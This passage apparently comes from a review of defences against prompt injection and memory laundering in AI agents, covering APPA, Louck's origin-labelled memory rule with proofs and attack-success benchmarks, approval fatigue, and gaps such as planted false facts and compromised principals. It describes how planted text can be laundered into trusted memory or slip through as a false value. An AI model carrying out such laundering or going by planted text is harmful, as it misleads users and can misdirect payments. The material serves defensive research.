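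In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) look at what an agent can do after the system blocks an action. They prove that reading more documents can't help if the data is too untrusted or too confidential for the action, because reading never loosens the data's trust or confidentiality label. Their system therefore tells the agent what else it can do, which may be to finish an earlier step, get approval for that one call, or run the data through a cleaning program that the operator has registered.

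The agent can also avoid the problem by having a disposable copy of itself do the reading. Before opening a web page, the agent creates a copy with the same conversation and label, and specifies the form of the answer, such as a whole number from 0 to 500 or one of three hotel names. The copy reads the page and returns its answer, and then the system discards the copy's conversation. Because the answer can't contain free text, a planted command can't reach the original agent, though a false price that fits the form still can. The answers stay untrusted unless the operator decides to trust them.

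Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 simulated office workflows of their own design, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. APPA completed 87–91% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Two configurations of Fides completed 36–46%, and attacks succeeded 26–35% of the time. The comparison is unfair to Fides because the rules the team gave it omitted several things the workflows tested, such as the exact recipient and the required order of steps.

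With the full APPA system, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks. It completed 56.5% without disposable copies and 35.0% without the suggested routes, but the attacks still failed in both reduced versions. The block itself therefore provides the security, and the two features help the agent complete many more tasks after a block.

### Labels that last between sessions

An agent's labels must also persist in its memory, where laundering can remove them. Louck (June 2026) presents a memory system designed to prevent this, along with proofs and a benchmark.

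The system sets each memory's authority when the agent saves it, based on the channel it came through. Memories from the user or a verified tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an action but not justify it, and outside text has no authority over actions. A note or tool result based on outside text gets that text's label, so none of the laundering routes described earlier can raise its authority.

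Suppose the agent wants to take a consequential action that depends on a value v, such as the bank account for a payment. The system then applies this rule:

1. If no untrusted memory supplied v, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted principals confirm v, allow it.
3. If the user has just approved this exact action, allow it once.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A principal is a party with its own verified identity, such as a supplier register or a bank's confirmation service. Two principals are independent if different organisations or departments run them and they don't share a data source. Web pages are not principals, so even ten pages giving the same account number do not confirm it. The user's approval covers only one tool, value and amount, so nobody can swap the account afterwards.

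Louck's proofs use the following definition. A defence D gives each memory x a level of authority, D(x). It is malleable if some laundering step τ can raise that level without the consent of the user or a trusted party:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

The system is secure if no untrusted memory ever causes a consequential action without two independent confirmations or fresh user approval. There are three theorems:

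- Insufficiency: any defence that decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation record that depends on the content, is malleable, and an attacker can break security.
- Necessity: if the system doesn't record origin when it saves a memory, an attacker can break security.
- Sufficiency: a system that fixes authority by origin and raises it only under the rule above isn't malleable, and stays secure.

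Louck established these results by having a program check every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two principals. The check for the sufficiency theorem covered 3,270 reachable states. To extend that theorem to larger memories, Louck also checked that no single step can turn a secure state into an insecure one, and argued by hand that this doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. The argument is convincing, partly because the rule for allowing an action is almost the same as the definition of security. The theorem mainly rules out loopholes from combinations of steps.

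### Louck's benchmark

The benchmark compares five types of defence on eight models from six companies. A direct attack leaves the planted text in memory as it arrived, while a laundering attack first disguises the text's origin. The last two columns cover legitimate actions.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundering attack succeeds | Allowed automatically: two trusted confirmations | Allowed automatically: untrusted source only |
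| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Flow control that trusts stored memory | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's system | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck's system stopped all 192 attempts by each laundering route, so the true success rate of these attacks is probably below 2%. It also stopped every attack in 96 runs with Mem0, a widely used memory product. Without a defence, half of the attacks on Mem0 succeeded.

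The results for the other defences depend on how Louck built them. The row for flow control is meant to represent systems like CaMeL and Fides. Louck assumed these systems treat everything in memory as trusted, and under that assumption the result is the same as with no defence. A system that saved its labels with its memories, as SPA does from one request to the next, might do much better.

Louck's version of derivation tracking, modelled on MemLineage, trusts a memory when its history is unclear. A stricter version that refused in such cases stopped the attacks that used the agent's own summaries, but 74% of the attacks that went through a trusted tool still succeeded. The stricter version also refused every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

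All of Louck's guarantees assume that the system labels each memory's origin correctly when it saves it. Louck tested part of this assumption by having trusted principals confirm a false value. One compromised principal wasn't enough for the attack to succeed, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of runs. Requiring three confirmations brought this back to 0%. If both compromised principals belonged to the same organisation, the system counted them as one and refused.

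The rule gives much less protection when the false value has a trusted label. Suppose a finance employee copies a fraudster's account number into the approved list, as in the last section. The number did not come from an untrusted memory, so step 1 allows the payment and the system never looks for a second source.

### Asking the user

Many of these systems ask the user when their rules would block something useful. In Louck's benchmark, the system asked about every legitimate action that relied only on an untrusted source. How often it would ask in practice depends on how often two independent trusted sources exist, which nobody has measured.

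People who see many approval requests stop reading them. Meta warns that users may confirm them blindly, and most developers in the Anthropic test described earlier failed to refuse a dangerous command.

A system can make fewer requests for human approval if it tells the planning model about the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on Fides and looks for plans that do the task without breaking a rule. On two benchmarks, it completed more tasks and relied less on people than earlier systems that enforced the same rules without showing them to the planner.

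Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions still hold, and grouping related actions into one approval request. Louck and APPA instead tie each approval to a single exact action. Reuse seems reasonable for a series of searches, but a payment to a new account is worth a separate approval request.

Fewer approval requests would help only if the user could answer them correctly. An employee who sees the account number from the fraudster's email cannot tell that it is false without calling the hotel or checking the approved list. If they approve it anyway, they authorise a payment to an untrusted account number.

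The operator also has to decide which actions are consequential. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an ordinary app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent's purpose changes with each request. An agent asked to comment on a problem report needs to write to one text box, but one asked to summarise the report doesn't need to write anything.

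### False facts that only change an answer

Suppose the contractor changes the Lisbon limit on the wiki page from €140 to €180, and an employee asks the agent for the limit. The agent answers €180. It takes no consequential action and sends no private data, so it breaks none of these rules.

The biggest gap in this approach, which its designers acknowledge, is that retrieved text can still distort an agent's answers. Costa and colleagues note that a planted email could make the agent return an empty summary of a mailbox. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the problems its rule doesn't address. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence, and deliberately excludes them from the guarantee.

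These restrictions do not cover most attacks on question answering and web research, such as PoisonedRAG and the invented products. A deep-research agent that only writes reports has few actions to block.

An operator could treat the agent's answer as an action. SPA checks each item before displaying it, as it checks the inputs to a tool. This could stop confidential data from appearing where it shouldn't, but a web research agent that couldn't display untrusted text would have almost nothing to report. Louck's system displays such text with its origin. The employee would then see that the €180 limit came from a wiki page and not from the travel policy, and could decide whether to check the limit.

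If the employee doesn't verify the false limit, it can still affect a payment. They might tell the agent to book a room for €170, believing this is within the limit. Because the instruction comes from the user, it is labelled as trusted, and the booking passes every check.
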